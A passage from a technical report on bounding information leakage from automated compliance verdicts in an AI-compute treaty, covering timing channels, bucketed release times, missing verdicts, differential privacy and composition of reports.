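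Cankaya says the prover's relay can defeat timing leaks by releasing verdicts in batches or at random times. Random times do this completely only if the relay chooses them independently of when each verdict is ready. Adding a random delay to each verdict's arrival time still reveals some of the original timing. The release times reveal nothing about how long the checks took if the relay draws them in advance and every verdict is ready by its release time.

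### Fixed release times

Restricting verdicts to a few permitted release times, a technique known as *bucketing*, directly limits the number of possible observations. With k release times, timing can add at most log2 k bits per verdict. For a daily verdict with a one-hour window, the limits are:

| Release times in the hour | Most bits from timing, per verdict | Most bits from timing, per year | Longest added delay |
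|---|---|---|---|
| Every second | 11.8 | 4,312 | 1 second |
| Every minute | 5.9 | 2,156 | 1 minute |
| Every 15 minutes | 2 | 730 | 15 minutes |
| Every 30 minutes | 1 | 365 | 30 minutes |
| Only at the end | 0 | 0 | 1 hour |

A single release time prevents timing from leaking any bits and delays each verdict by at most an hour, while with random delays averaging an hour, timing can still leak several bits per verdict. These figures assume that every verdict is ready before the window closes and that the calendar, rather than the prover's activity, determines when verdicts are due. If a verdict were issued each time the prover started a new run, the number of verdicts would reveal the number of runs, even if every verdict were released at noon.

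Verdicts released in batches can still leak information through their order. A batch of 20 verdicts, each labelled with the record it refers to, has 20! possible orders, which can carry 61 bits. Cankaya and colleagues encountered a similar problem in their design for a network gateway, which buffers data packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. They estimated that the number of packets in a 10-millisecond window could still carry up to 19 bits, and that the order of packets could carry even more. They were concerned about a prover sending information out of its own data centre, so these figures do not measure leakage to the verifier. Their remedy of fixing both the number of items in each window and their order would also work for verdicts.

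### When two release times are too many

A system can leak an entire secret through timing even if it releases responses at only a few possible times. Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, describe a system that always gives the same answer and has only two possible response times. With each question, the attacker chooses a position in the secret, and the response time depends on the bit in that position. The attacker can therefore learn an n-bit secret in n questions from the timing alone.

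Their other example shows that bucketing can work much better. A badly written login program compares a password with the attacker's guess one bit at a time and stops at the first wrong bit. Its running time reveals how many leading bits were correct, so an attacker can find an n-bit password in about n guesses. With k evenly spaced release times, the attacker has to guess a whole block of n/k bits before the timing changes, which takes on the order of 2^(n/k) guesses. For a 256-bit password, that is around 2^128 guesses with two release times, which is out of reach, but only about 65,000 per block with sixteen.

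Terauchi and Antonopoulos proved that bucketing protects a deterministic system if its response time does not depend on the attacker's inputs and its answers are secure on their own. The response time may still depend on the secret, but repeating or changing the question gives the attacker no new timing information, so with k release times, timing can reveal at most log2 k bits about a fixed secret. A system might not meet this condition if the verifier can choose which records to audit, because some records may take longer to check than others.

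Cryptographers often have a different protection called *blinding*, which randomizes the data that a device processes so that the attacker doesn't know what each measurement refers to. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, showed that blinding slows the leak but that an attacker eventually learns all the information available. Combining it with bucketing gives a much smaller limit. If the secret stays the same and each measurement involves fresh, independent randomness, only the number of results at each release time matters, just as only the total number of fails mattered for honest checks with independent errors. After n measurements, each of these k numbers lies between 0 and n, so

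leakage ≤ k log2(n+1)

*A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks* (Köpf and Dürmuth, 2009) proposed this bound for bucketing with blinding. For 365 verdicts and four release times, it gives 34 bits, compared with 730 if the order could matter. Counting only combinations that add up to 365 lowers the bound to 23 bits.

Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, derived tighter bounds for min-entropy leakage. They also proved that blinding and bucketing together preserve a standard form of security for public-key encryption, even when attackers can measure timing. The same counting argument would apply to a treaty stream only if its daily variations were independent and the secret stayed fixed. A rigged device could encode information in the order of its release times, so the prover would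 have to use the 730-bit limit for such a device.

### Schedules that change after a late verdict

A single fixed release time must allow for the slowest check, so if most checks take one hour but a few take a day, every verdict has to wait a day. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) proposed a more flexible scheme in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*. A device between the system and the observer predicts when each result will be ready and releases it at the predicted time. If a result is late, the device switches to a slower schedule, often by doubling the predicted time. While the predictions hold, the observer learns almost nothing from the timing, so most of the leakage comes from when the schedule changes. The device can meet any chosen leakage limit, but a lower limit makes the system slower.

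Zhang and colleagues extended this to systems that handle different types of request, such as web servers. They allowed each type a certain number of late results, l, before further delays would affect its schedule more severely. For M requests of R types, with a maximum processing time of T, their limit is

leakage ≤ log2(M+1) × ((R−1)(l+1) + log2(T+1) + 1)

The formula assumes that the predictions depend only on public information. It grows with the logarithm of the number of requests if the other quantities stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on a web page that needed 49 requests, with l = 5 and a maximum of 300 seconds per request. The formula gives these limits for 100,000 requests:

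| Request types | Limit in bits | Effect on page loading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 253 | Almost three times as long |
| 7 | 751 | About 30% longer |
| 49 | 4,937 | About 30% longer |

Zhang and colleagues reported the middle result as less than 850 bits. More types allow better predictions, but each type can have late results of its own. Going from 7 types to 49 increased the limit more than sixfold but made the page hardly any faster.

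For 365 daily verdicts of one type, with a first prediction of one hour and a maximum of 24 hours, timing can leak at most 48 bits a year. Two fixed release times a day would allow 365 bits. However, late checks delay all later verdicts. Five late checks would raise the predicted time from one hour to 32 hours, which is over the maximum, and in the simplest version of the scheme it would not come down.

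Another approach allows the schedule to change only at set times. In *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel While Making Information Leakage and Program Efficiency Trade-offs*, Fletcher, Ren and colleagues (2014) applied it to a secure processor whose memory accesses an observer could time. The processor divides its running time into E periods and chooses one of R fixed access rates for each, so

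leakage ≤ E log2 R

One version leaked at most 32 bits and made programs about 20% slower than the same memory system without timing protection. The bound assumes that the processor accesses memory at exactly the chosen rate, making dummy accesses when it has nothing to fetch. If a prover could choose one of four verdict schedules each quarter, its choices would reveal at most 8 bits a year. But the prover would have to choose a schedule slow enough for every check that quarter.

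Designers can also start with a limit on delay and look for the best protection within it. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) describes a tool that adds delays to a program to preserve as much uncertainty about the secret as possible. In an example that allowed up to 60% extra running time, the remaining Shannon entropy rose from 7.3 to 9.7 bits. The most exposed secrets benefited far more. Before the change, an attacker could identify some of them on the first guess, while afterwards even the most exposed took an average of 193.5 guesses. The tool did better than bucketing on the same example, which shows that protection depends on which secrets share a release time as well as on the number of release times.

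### Missing verdicts as a third answer

A verifier expecting a verdict at noon learns something if none arrives. A missing verdict therefore counts as another possible output:

| What the verifier can observe each day | Possible values | Most bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at one fixed time | 2 | 365 |
| Pass, fail or nothing | 3 | 579 |
| Pass, fail, or nothing with one of two stated reasons | 4 | 730 |
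| Pass or fail at any second in an hour, or nothing | 7,201 | 4,677 |

Silence hardly changes the total when the verifier can already see precise arrival times, but it adds more than half when every verdict arrives at the same time, because the verifier otherwise has so little to observe. Detailed error messages add more, so the prover might prefer to record the cause of a failure privately and release it only during an investigation.

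Withholding a verdict can still reveal what it would have been. If the verifier knows that the prover blocks only failing verdicts, a missing verdict is as informative as a fail. Silence is more ambiguous when ordinary equipment failures also cause missing verdicts, but it can still leak information if equipment fails more often under certain workloads.

Ordinary failures could be common. Using data from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, Cankaya and colleagues estimated one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computation). At that rate, an auditing environment with 100 GPUs would have 17 or 18 failures a year. If each failure caused a missing verdict, the rules would have to allow at least that many gaps. The choice of which 17 of 365 daily verdicts are missing could carry 96 bits.

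The auditing environment can avoid most of these gaps by retrying a failed check before the release time. If there is time for three attempts and each fails independently 5% of the time, a verdict would go missing about once in 8,000 days. The verifier should not see the individual attempts, because their number could reveal something about the workload.

### Deliberate faults

Retries don't help if someone causes the failures on purpose. All the computers in Cankaya's auditing environment must agree, so the one the verifier trusts can block any verdict. If that computer is rigged, it can block verdicts depending on a secret, and the verifier learns something from whether a verdict appears. Cankaya counts this as one bit per event and proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate before investigating. Cankaya leaves open what leakage from technical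 failures and retries would be acceptable.

If each scheduled check counts as an event, a rigged computer can leak one bit per check by either producing a verdict or not, for up to 365 bits a year. Capping faults at three a year lowers the limit to 22.95 bits, the same as for a cap of three fails. The limit is higher than 3 bits because the verifier also sees the dates of the faults. If the stream can show up to three fails and up to three missing verdicts a year, the combined limit is 45.9 bits.

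Requiring only two of the three computers to agree before releasing a verdict could reduce this kind of leakage, because the verifier's computer could not block a verdict by itself. But the prover's computer and the third party's could then outvote it, so the verifier would have to trust that those two were not working together. Cankaya's requirement for full agreement protects the verifier from being outvoted, but it lets any one computer stop a verdict.

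The relay could instead send a fail whenever it has no verdict at the release time. The verifier would see only two possible values, so the limit would return to 1 bit a day. But every hardware failure would look like a possible treaty violation and use up one of the few fails that a capped stream allows.

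## Adding noise to verdicts and converting differential privacy into bits

A prover can make verdicts less revealing by randomly making some of them wrong. Before sending each verdict to the verifier, a device swaps pass and fail with a set probability. Survey researchers use the same technique, called *randomised response*, for embarrassing questions. No single answer proves anything about the person who gave it, but researchers who know the probability of a swap can still estimate how common each answer is.

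*Differential privacy* is the standard guarantee for methods like this. A method has ε-differential privacy (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if changing one protected record alters the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε:

C(y|x) ≤ e^ε × C(y|x′), for every output y and all x and x′ that differ in one record

At ε = 0 the record has no effect on the output, and a larger ε means weaker protection. The definition comes from work on databases of people, where one record usually holds one person's data. In the simplest treaty case, the only record is the true verdict.

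### Flipping a pass or a fail

For a chosen ε, the device sends the true verdict with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and the opposite one with probability 1/(1+e^ε). The first probability is e^ε times the second, the largest ratio the definition allows. At ε = 1, the device flips 26.9% of verdicts. The largest entry in each column of the channel table is 0.731, so the min-capacity is log2(0.731 + 0.731), or 0.548 bits.

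| ε | Verdicts flipped | Min-capacity in bits | Shannon capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.070 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.316 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.548 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.817 | 0.473 |
| 4.6 | 1.0% | 0.986 | 0.919 |

At ε = 0.1 very little leaks, but the verdict is barely better than a coin toss. Shannon capacity falls much faster than min-capacity as ε shrinks, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions of two neighbouring inputs is at most ε or ε² nats, whichever is smaller (Ünsal and Önen, 2022, *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy*). Halving a small ε therefore roughly halves the min-capacity but quarters the Shannon capacity.

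The noise also slows a rigged device's leak, provided the coin is in the relay and the device is behind the relay. At ε = 1, a year of daily verdicts can leak at most 365 × 0.548 = 200 bits about a signing key. The device would need about 1,600 days, instead of 256, to send all 256 bits of the key reliably. The prover has to trust the coin for this to work, and so does the verifier, because a prover who controlled the coin could turn a real fail into a pass and blame chance.

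### The general conversion

Suppose the guarantee covers every pair of possible secrets, so that any two of them count as differing in one record. Pick one secret, x0, as a reference. In each column of the channel table, no entry can exceed e^ε × C(y|x0), so the largest entry can't either. The entries in the row for x0 add up to 1, so the column maxima add up to at most e^ε. Taking logarithms gives

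min-capacity ≤ log2(e^ε) = ε log2 e = 1.44ε bits

According to *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019), the argument works if no secret makes any output more than e^ε times as likely as it is on average. It doesn't need a particular reference secret.

For a pass-or-fail verdict, the conversion is often useless. Such a verdict can leak at most 1 bit because it has only two possible values, and the conversion gives a higher limit than that once ε exceeds ln 2, or 0.693. At ε = 1 it gives a limit of 1.44 bits, while randomised response leaks 0.548. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.144 bits, about twice what randomised response leaks.

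Barthe and Köpf proved a better limit for a secret with two possible values, log2(2e^ε/(1+e^ε)), which randomised response reaches exactly. As Ünsal and Önen explain, this limit holds however many outputs there are, so adding an "unsure" verdict would not raise it. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2015), in *On the information leakage of differentially-private mechanisms*, extended it to a record with v possible values:

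leakage ≤ log2( v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) )

An earlier paper, *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010), gave a limit of 2ε log2 e, twice the general conversion. The newer formula is always below the general conversion but approaches it as v grows. For the 365 possible start days at ε = 1, it gives 1.436 bits instead of 1.443. A single pass-or-fail verdict leaks at most 0.548 bits at the same ε, because it has only two outputs.

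The conversion can work well for a whole transcript, even without added noise. In the 365-day example, the false alarm rate is 10% on the start day and 1% on other days. A fail on day 100 is therefore ten times as likely if the run began on day 100 as if it began on day 200, and a pass on day 200 is 1.1 times as likely. All other verdicts have the same probabilities in both cases, so no transcript is more than 11 times as likely under one start day as under another. The year's ε is therefore ln 11, or 2.4, and the conversion gives log2 11 = 3.5 bits, close to the 3.3 from the direct calculation.

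The conversion gives a loose bound for the day 100 verdict taken by itself. The worst ratio is 10, so the bound is 3.3 bits, but the min-capacity is only 0.124 bits. The ratio of 10 comes from a fail, which is rare under every start day, and ε depends only on the most revealing output, however rarely it occurs.

### Databases with many records

Differential privacy normally promises something only about databases that differ in one record. If they differ in d records, the probabilities can differ by a factor of e^(εd), so the protection weakens quickly as more records change. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, worked out what this means for leakage about the entire database. With u records that can each take v values,

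leakage ≤ u log2( v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) )

They also showed that for every u, v and ε, some method leaks exactly this much. Barthe and Köpf had already published a limit for whole databases, though not the lowest possible one, and had found that any valid limit must be at least u log2(2e^ε/(1+e^ε)). This is the leakage from applying randomised response separately to u yes-or-no records.

If the database is a year of true daily verdicts, u is 365 and v is 2. At most 200 of the 365 bits can leak at ε = 1, and at most 25.7 at ε = 0.1. An ε that seems moderate can offer almost no protection to the database as a whole. With 100 yes-or-no records and ε = 5, up to 99.03 of the 100 bits can leak, and at that maximum the attacker has a better than even chance of guessing all 100 records correctly.

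Releasing less helps more than the formula suggests. If the prover publishes only one pass-or-fail verdict about the whole year, the limit from the 2011 paper becomes

leakage ≤ log2( 2e^(uε) / (1 + e^(uε)) )

which stays below 1 bit however many records there are.

### Rare disclosures

Many practical systems use a weaker guarantee with a second parameter, δ (delta), which allows a small extra probability on top of the usual factor:

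Pr[output in S | x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output in S | x′] + δ, for every set S of outputs

δ is often described as a small chance of failure, and the consequences of that failure depend on the size of the secret. Imagine a device that prints the prover's whole signing key with probability one in a million and otherwise prints nothing. It satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 10^−6. Its mutual information with a random 256-bit key is only 0.00026 bits. But it raises the chance of guessing the key from 1 in 2^256 to about one in a million, which is a min-entropy leakage of 236 bits.

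The derivation of the general conversion can include δ. Group the outputs by the secret that makes each one most likely. Each group other than the reference secret's own can add at most δ to the sum of the column maxima, so for N possible secrets

min-capacity ≤ log2( e^ε + (N − 1)δ )

With 365 start days and δ = 10^−6, the extra term is negligible. For a 256-bit key, δ would have to be well below 2^−256 for the term to be negligible.

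With many records, the weaker guarantee, which allows a δ, doesn't limit mutual information. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that for a database of n bits, the mutual information is at most proportional to εn without δ, but can come arbitrarily close to n with even an exponentially small δ, however small ε is. A prover that accepts a δ therefore needs a separate limit in bits, such as one based on the number of possible transcripts.

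The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because a low leakage in bits puts no limit on ε. Suppose the device prints the start day instead of the key, again with probability one in a million. Its min-entropy leakage is about 0.0005 bits, but its ε is infinite, because it prints "day 100" with probability one in a million if the run began that day and zero otherwise. A pass-or-fail check that never makes a mistake has an infinite ε for the same reason.

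Alvim and colleagues attribute the mismatch to min-entropy leakage averaging over outputs and depending on the prior, while ε does neither. They suggest that an average measure suits companies, which can tolerate an occasional breach, while differential privacy suits an individual, for whom one breach could be catastrophic. A state with a single signing key is closer to the individual, since one breach could be catastrophic for it too.

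### What counts as one record

A data centre has no obvious unit to treat as a record, unlike a database of patients. A record could be one day's entry, one training run or everything that happened in a year, and this choice matters at least as much as the value of ε.

Suppose the record is the state's one large training run, and the treaty asks whether that run exceeded the cap. A legal run and an illegal one then differ in one record, so the guarantee limits how differently the verdict can treat them:

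chance of catching a violation ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate

The differential privacy guarantee conceals whether a violation occurred, which is what the verifier is entitled to learn. With a false alarm rate of 1% and ε = 1, the check can catch at most 2.7% of violations. To catch 99% of them at that false alarm rate, ε must be at least ln 99, or about 4.6. No kind of noise can avoid this limit, because the definition of differential privacy caps the detection rate at e^ε times the false alarm rate.

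Noise makes more sense when the protected record is only a small part of what the verifier wants to know. If the treaty limits total computation over a year, for example, the prover could protect each day's entry while still revealing an approximate total. The next table compares three protected periods for a year of daily verdicts under randomised response. Each protected period has a total ε of 1, split equally among its days.

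| Protected period | Verdicts flipped | Limit for the year in bits | Average fails if the true verdict is always pass | Average fails if it is always fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 26.9% | 200 | 98 | 267 |
| Any 30 days | 49.2% | 8.7 | 179 | 186 |
| The whole year | 49.9% | 0.72 | 182.3 | 182.7 |

Noise that protects single days still lets a verifier distinguish a year of compliance from a year of constant violation, but it gives little protection to a military project that lasts for months. Protecting the whole year hides the project but makes the verdicts worthless, because chance alone changes the number of fails by about ten, far more than the difference in the last row.

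A prover that wants to protect the whole year should release one noisy verdict instead of 365. At ε = 1, a single verdict on the whole year is right 73% of the time. If the prover splits the same ε over 365 verdicts about the same fact, the majority verdict is right only 51% of the time.

### Adding up epsilon over a year

Under *basic composition*, the values of ε for successive releases add up. With 365 verdicts at ε = 0.1, each depending on the same secret, the total is 36.5, or 52.7 bits under the general conversion. Adding the min-capacities instead gives a smaller total, 365 × 0.070 = 25.7 bits, because it takes into account that each verdict has only two values. If the noise in each verdict is independent, a prover that wants a limit in bits should therefore convert each verdict's ε to bits before adding.

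*Advanced composition* gives a lower total at the price of a δ. It relies on the fact that independent errors partly cancel, so it is unlikely that every noisy verdict will point strongly towards the true secret. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010) that k releases at ε each have a combined value of

ε′ = ε √(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 365 daily verdicts with ε = 0.1 each and δ = 10^−6, the formula gives a total ε of 13.9, compared with 36.5 from simple addition. With ε = 1 each, it gives 728, about twice the 365 from simple addition. For a year of verdicts at this δ, the formula gives a lower total than simple addition only if the daily ε is below about 0.55.

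The lower total ε may not mean fewer bits. An ε of 13.9 converts to 20 bits, but δ adds a term that raises the limit for the signing key to 236 bits, far above the 25.7 from adding min-capacities. For the start day, both methods give limits above the 8.5 bits the secret holds. With this δ, advanced composition gives the lowest limit only for secrets of roughly 20 to 45 bits.

*A Bounded-Noise Mechanism for Differential Privacy* is more useful for numerical reports than for verdicts. It describes a way to answer k questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers, with errors proportional to √(k log(1/δ))/ε. Simply adding up the privacy loss from each question would make the errors grow in proportion to k. The error never exceeds a stated maximum, which would help if a treaty allowed a fixed tolerance on reported quantities.

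A prover might also publish a running total, such as the number of fails so far. Each day's entry affects every later total, so if each total gets fresh noise, the privacy loss from one entry can accumulate over as many as 365 releases in a year. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2010), Dwork, Naor and colleagues avoided this by dividing time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on. They added noise once to each block's count, then summed a few of these noisy counts to get each running total. Over a year, each day belongs to at most nine blocks, and each total uses at most eight.

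When Laplace noise is added to blocks to protect any one day at ε = 1, the running total over a year has a standard error of at most 36 fails, compared with 516 if every total gets fresh noise. The prover could do slightly better over one year by adding noise once to each day's entry and summing the entries, which gives an error of 27 at the end of December. Blocks are more accurate over longer periods. Over ten years, their error would never exceed about 56, while the simple sum would be off by about 85 at the end. A verifier couldn't spot a single violation with any of these errors, so running totals suit rules about large cumulative amounts.

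### When one day predicts the next

A privacy guarantee for one day protects little if neighbouring days are alike. Suppose a training run lasts 28 days and would change the true verdict on each of them. At ε = 0.1 a day, the verdicts for those 28 days can be up to e^2.8, or about 16, times as likely with the run as without it.

In *Quantifying Differential Privacy under Temporal Correlations* (2017), Cao, Yoshikawa and colleagues measured how much other days' releases reveal about a particular day to an attacker who knows how likely each state is to follow another. The leakage about that day can grow as more releases arrive, including those from later days. It may level off or keep growing, depending on the strength of the correlation and the amount of noise.

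In the extreme case, the fact never changes, so every daily verdict answers the same yes-or-no question. With noise at ε = 0.1, one verdict lets the verifier guess correctly 52.5% of the time. After a year, the majority verdict is correct 83% of the time, which is a leakage of 0.73 bits out of 1.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues point out that differential privacy, by design, does not prevent this kind of inference. It limits how much one record influences the output, but an attacker may still learn about that record from others that resemble it. Limits in bits on the whole database are more robust here because Alvim and colleagues proved theirs for every prior, including those in which the records are closely related. The limit of 25.7 bits for a year at ε = 0.1 a day is therefore still valid.

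### The cost to the verifier

At ε = 1, a prover that always complies would show about 98 fails a year and would reach a cap of three fails after about eleven days. Reducing the false alarms added by the noise to one a year would require ε = 5.9, and each verdict would then still have a min-capacity of 0.996 bits.

The verifier could ask for several independently noisy copies of the same verdict and go with the majority:

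| Copies at ε = 1 | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% |
| 21 | 1.15% |
| 23 | 0.87% |

It therefore takes 23 copies to get the error below 1%. Together they have an ε of 23 by basic composition and leak 0.987 bits about the true verdict, which is almost all the information it contains. A single verdict with a 1% chance of being flipped is nearly as accurate, with an ε of only 4.6. If the verifier needs that accuracy, the prover should add less noise from the start. At ε = 0.1 per copy, a majority vote would need about 2,200 copies, or six years of daily verdicts.

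In these calculations the secret is the true verdict, so accuracy and leakage are the same thing. If the secret is something else, noise can reduce leakage while leaving some useful information, but the reduction may not justify the lost accuracy. The day 100 verdict leaks 0.124 bits about the start day because of false alarms. Randomised response at ε = 1 would cut this to 0.059 bits but make more than a quarter of all verdicts wrong. Better screening software that halved the false alarm rate on the first day of a large run, from 10% to 5%, would cut the leakage to 0.057 bits and make the verdicts more accurate.

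The prover also has to prevent copies it didn't agree to. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollback attack, in which someone who controls a computer restores its enclave to an earlier state. The enclave then has no record of having answered, so it answers again with fresh noise. After enough repetitions, the attacker can average the noise away. For verdicts, the remedy would be to draw the noise once per check, store the noisy verdict where a rollback can't affect it, and resend that verdict whenever somebody requests a retry.

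### Noise on the verdict does not cover its timing

A noisy verdict can reveal the true one to someone who also knows how long it took to produce. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2024) gives an example. A program reads a secret bit and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to output that bit or its opposite. It takes six steps to output the true bit and seven to output the opposite. Neither the output nor the running time reveals anything alone, because each is equally likely to take either of its two values whatever the secret is. Someone who sees both can determine the secret with certainty, because the running time shows whether the output is the true bit or its opposite.

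Testing the verdicts and their timing separately would have found no leak. The framework therefore measures the privacy of the running time *given the output*. If the output is differentially private with parameters ε1 and δ1, and the timing given the output is differentially private with ε2 and δ2, then the output and timing together are differentially private with parameters of at most ε1 + ε2 and δ1 + δ2. For a verdict that covers every pair of secrets, the prover can put these sums into the conversion formula.

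The framework first limits how much one record can change the running time, then adds a random delay large enough to hide that change. If the largest change is t and the delay follows a Laplace distribution centred on μ, with no negative values, then

δ = 2e^(−ε(μ − t)/t)

Suppose hosting a military model adds exactly five minutes to a check. With δ = 10^−6, the average delay has to be 78 minutes at ε = 1 and about 12 hours at ε = 0.1. These delays protect a single verdict's timing, and the ε for timing adds up over the year as the ε for the verdicts does.

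Random delay seems to make some δ unavoidable, since a device cannot send a result before computing it. If the check takes at least an hour without the military model and at least 65 minutes with it, a verdict that arrives at 62 minutes shows that the model was absent. A fixed release time avoids the problem. Ratliff and Vadhan (2025), in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, note that waiting for the longest possible running time needs no δ if the largest possible input is public.

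That condition could matter for a treaty, because if the number of training runs is secret and has no agreed maximum, no release time is late enough for every case. Ratliff and Vadhan proved that programs can still protect both output and timing without a δ, but only by sometimes giving a useless answer. The chance of a useless answer shrinks as the dataset grows in their more favourable model of a computer, but stays above some fixed level in the less favourable one. A treaty could avoid these useless answers by setting a public maximum on the number of records in each check. In the proofs, time is the number of steps a program takes on an idealised machine, and Ratliff and Vadhan leave protection against someone with a real clock to future work.

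Kirschte and colleagues measured the problem on a real system that trains decision trees with an ε of 0.1. They trained 500 models on very small datasets and another 500 on datasets that differed by one record, then tried to tell the two groups apart by running time. A cut-off at 2.64 seconds correctly identified 29% of one group while wrongly flagging 0.2% of the other. With an ε of 0.1, it should have identified at most about 0.22%. They rewrote the program so that its steps and memory accesses no longer depended on the data's contents, and calculated a limit on the leak that remained when datasets differed in size.

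The noise generator can leak information too. According to *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025), Jin and colleagues showed in 2022 that generators designed to avoid rounding errors still revealed information through how long they took to run. If the time depends on the size of the random number, an observer can estimate the noise and subtract it.

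A well-built noise generator doesn't help if the attacker can rerun the check. Kirschte and colleagues found that ElephantDP, an earlier defence against rollback, limited how many answers left the enclave but let the computation run again, so an attacker could time each run without receiving another answer. Their design limits the number of computations instead. A treaty relay that sends one stored verdict at noon would hide the reruns from the verifier, but not from anyone who could watch the enclave's power use or memory directly.

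## Combining verdicts with declarations and other data

In addition to receiving verdicts, the verifier would have facts that a treaty requires the prover to declare, such as the number of chips in a data centre, and its own satellite images and power records. The prover can calculate an upper bound on the total leakage from its separate reports by adding their capacities, provided that the reports do not share a source of randomness. Adding leakages calculated under one particular prior can fail to give an upper bound, and an ε for noisy reports does not account for exact figures that the prover releases alongside them.

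### Adding capacities

Suppose a declaration has N1 possible values and a year's verdict stream has N2 possible transcripts. The verifier can see at most N1 × N2 different pairs, so the limit from counting is

leakage ≤ log2(N1 × N2) = log2 N1 + log2 N2

For deterministic reports, these logarithms are the capacities, so the capacities add. The counting limit also holds for reports that depend on chance, including rigged ones.

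If the prover declares its chip count in one of 1,024 bands, the declaration can leak 10 bits. A year of daily verdicts with at most three fails can leak 22.95 bits. Together they allow 8,299,341,824 pairs of declaration and verdict sequence, so the limit is 32.95 bits. Some pairs may be impossible, but excluding them lowers the limit only slightly. If clusters in the lowest 512 bands were too small to break the cap and never failed a check, the limit would fall to 31.95 bits. Repeating the declaration raises the limit much more. Four quarterly declarations of a count that can change may leak 40 bits, for a total of 62.95 bits with the verdicts.

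Counting overstates the leakage of noisy reports, so for these it is better to add min-capacities. If the noise in two reports is independent once the secret is fixed, the probability of seeing y1 and y2 together is C1(y1|x) × C2(y2|x). The largest value of this product over all secrets cannot exceed the product of the two separate maxima. Adding up all pairs gives

Σ over y1, y2 of the largest C1(y1|x) C2(y2|x) ≤ (Σ over y1 of the largest C1(y1|x)) × (Σ over y2 of the largest C2(y2|x))

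Taking logarithms shows that the joint min-capacity is at most the sum of the separate ones.

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) shows that this sum is exact when the reports concern separate secrets that can vary independently. The sum can be far too high when they concern the same secret. A report that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time has a min-capacity of 0.848 bits. For two such reports on the same question, the sum is 1.696 bits, but the joint min-capacity is still 0.848. The second report doesn't improve the verifier's chance of guessing correctly, because it either agrees with the first or cancels it out.

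The sum also covers a mixture of exact and noisy reports. The next table combines the exact chip-count band with different kinds of verdicts, using the min-capacities of randomised response:

| Verdicts released with the 10-bit declaration | Limit for the year in bits |
|---|---|
| Exact daily verdicts, at most three fails | 32.95 |
| Noisy daily verdicts, ε = 1 each | 210 |
| Noisy daily verdicts, ε = 0.1 each | 35.7 |
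| One noisy verdict on the whole year, ε = 1 | 10.5 |

Adding noise at ε = 0.1 makes nearly half the daily verdicts wrong, yet the limit on leaked bits is still higher than for exact verdicts with a cap on the number of fails.

### When reports share their noise

The sum of min-capacities can be less than the combined leakage if one report reveals the noise in another. For example, if a pass is 0 and a fail is 1, one report could contain a random bit and another the exclusive-or of that bit and the verdict (0 if they are equal, 1 if they differ). Each report alone is 0 half the time whatever the verdict is, so each has a min-capacity of zero. Anyone who has both can recover the verdict, so together they leak 1 bit. The rigged device that repeated or reversed its own earlier verdict used the same trick.

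A prover could cause this by accident if it flips verdicts at random with ε = 1 and later publishes the coin tosses to prove that the coin was fair. The tosses alone reveal nothing about the true verdicts, and a noisy verdict alone leaks at most 0.548 bits. With both, the verifier can undo every flip and learn the full bit. The counting limit still holds, since a toss and a verdict have four possible combinations and can leak at most 2 bits.

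A maintenance log can similarly increase leakage. Suppose that in the 365-day example, hardware failures cause all the false alarms on ordinary days, at a rate of 1%, and unfamiliar traffic raises the rate to 10% on the day the largest run begins. The prover publishes a log of its hardware failures, which alone leaks nothing about the start day because the failures are unrelated to it. But the verifier can use the log to discard every fail that hardware caused, and any remaining fail must have occurred on the start day. The verifier's chance of naming that day after a year rises from 2.7% with the verdicts alone to 9.3% with the log, and the leakage rises from 3.3 to 5.1 bits.

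Issa and colleagues defined a conditional form of maximal leakage for an observer with side information, and it leads to a sum that allows for shared noise. The prover takes one report as known, recalculates the channel table for the other, and finds the min-capacity of that new table. For reports A and B,

joint min-capacity ≤ min-capacity of A + the largest min-capacity of B over all possible values of A

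In the exclusive-or case this gives 0 + 1 = 1 bit. If A gives the verifier information only about the secret, the entries in B's table stay the same and some rows may drop out, so B's min-capacity cannot rise. It can rise only if A also gives the verifier information about B's noise. Before publishing technical records, a prover should therefore check whether they help explain its false alarms, delays or missing verdicts.

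### Leakage under a single prior

The chain rule for mutual information still gives an exact total when two reports share noise. In the exclusive-or case, the first report contributes 0 bits and the second contributes 1 bit once the verifier knows the first. A prover who measured the second report alone would find 0 bits.

If the noise in two reports is independent, knowing one cannot increase the average mutual information from the other, but it can increase it in particular cases. In the 16-band example, an exact verdict leaks 0.337 bits under an even prior. Suppose a declaration first places the run in one of eight pairs of neighbouring bands. One time in eight, it names the top pair, and the verdict then leaks a full bit by revealing which of the two equally likely bands is right. Otherwise the verdict adds nothing, because the verifier already knows that the run is under the cap. The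 verdict's average leak falls to 0.125 bits, but when the run is in the top pair, the verdict leaks about three times the original 0.337 bits.

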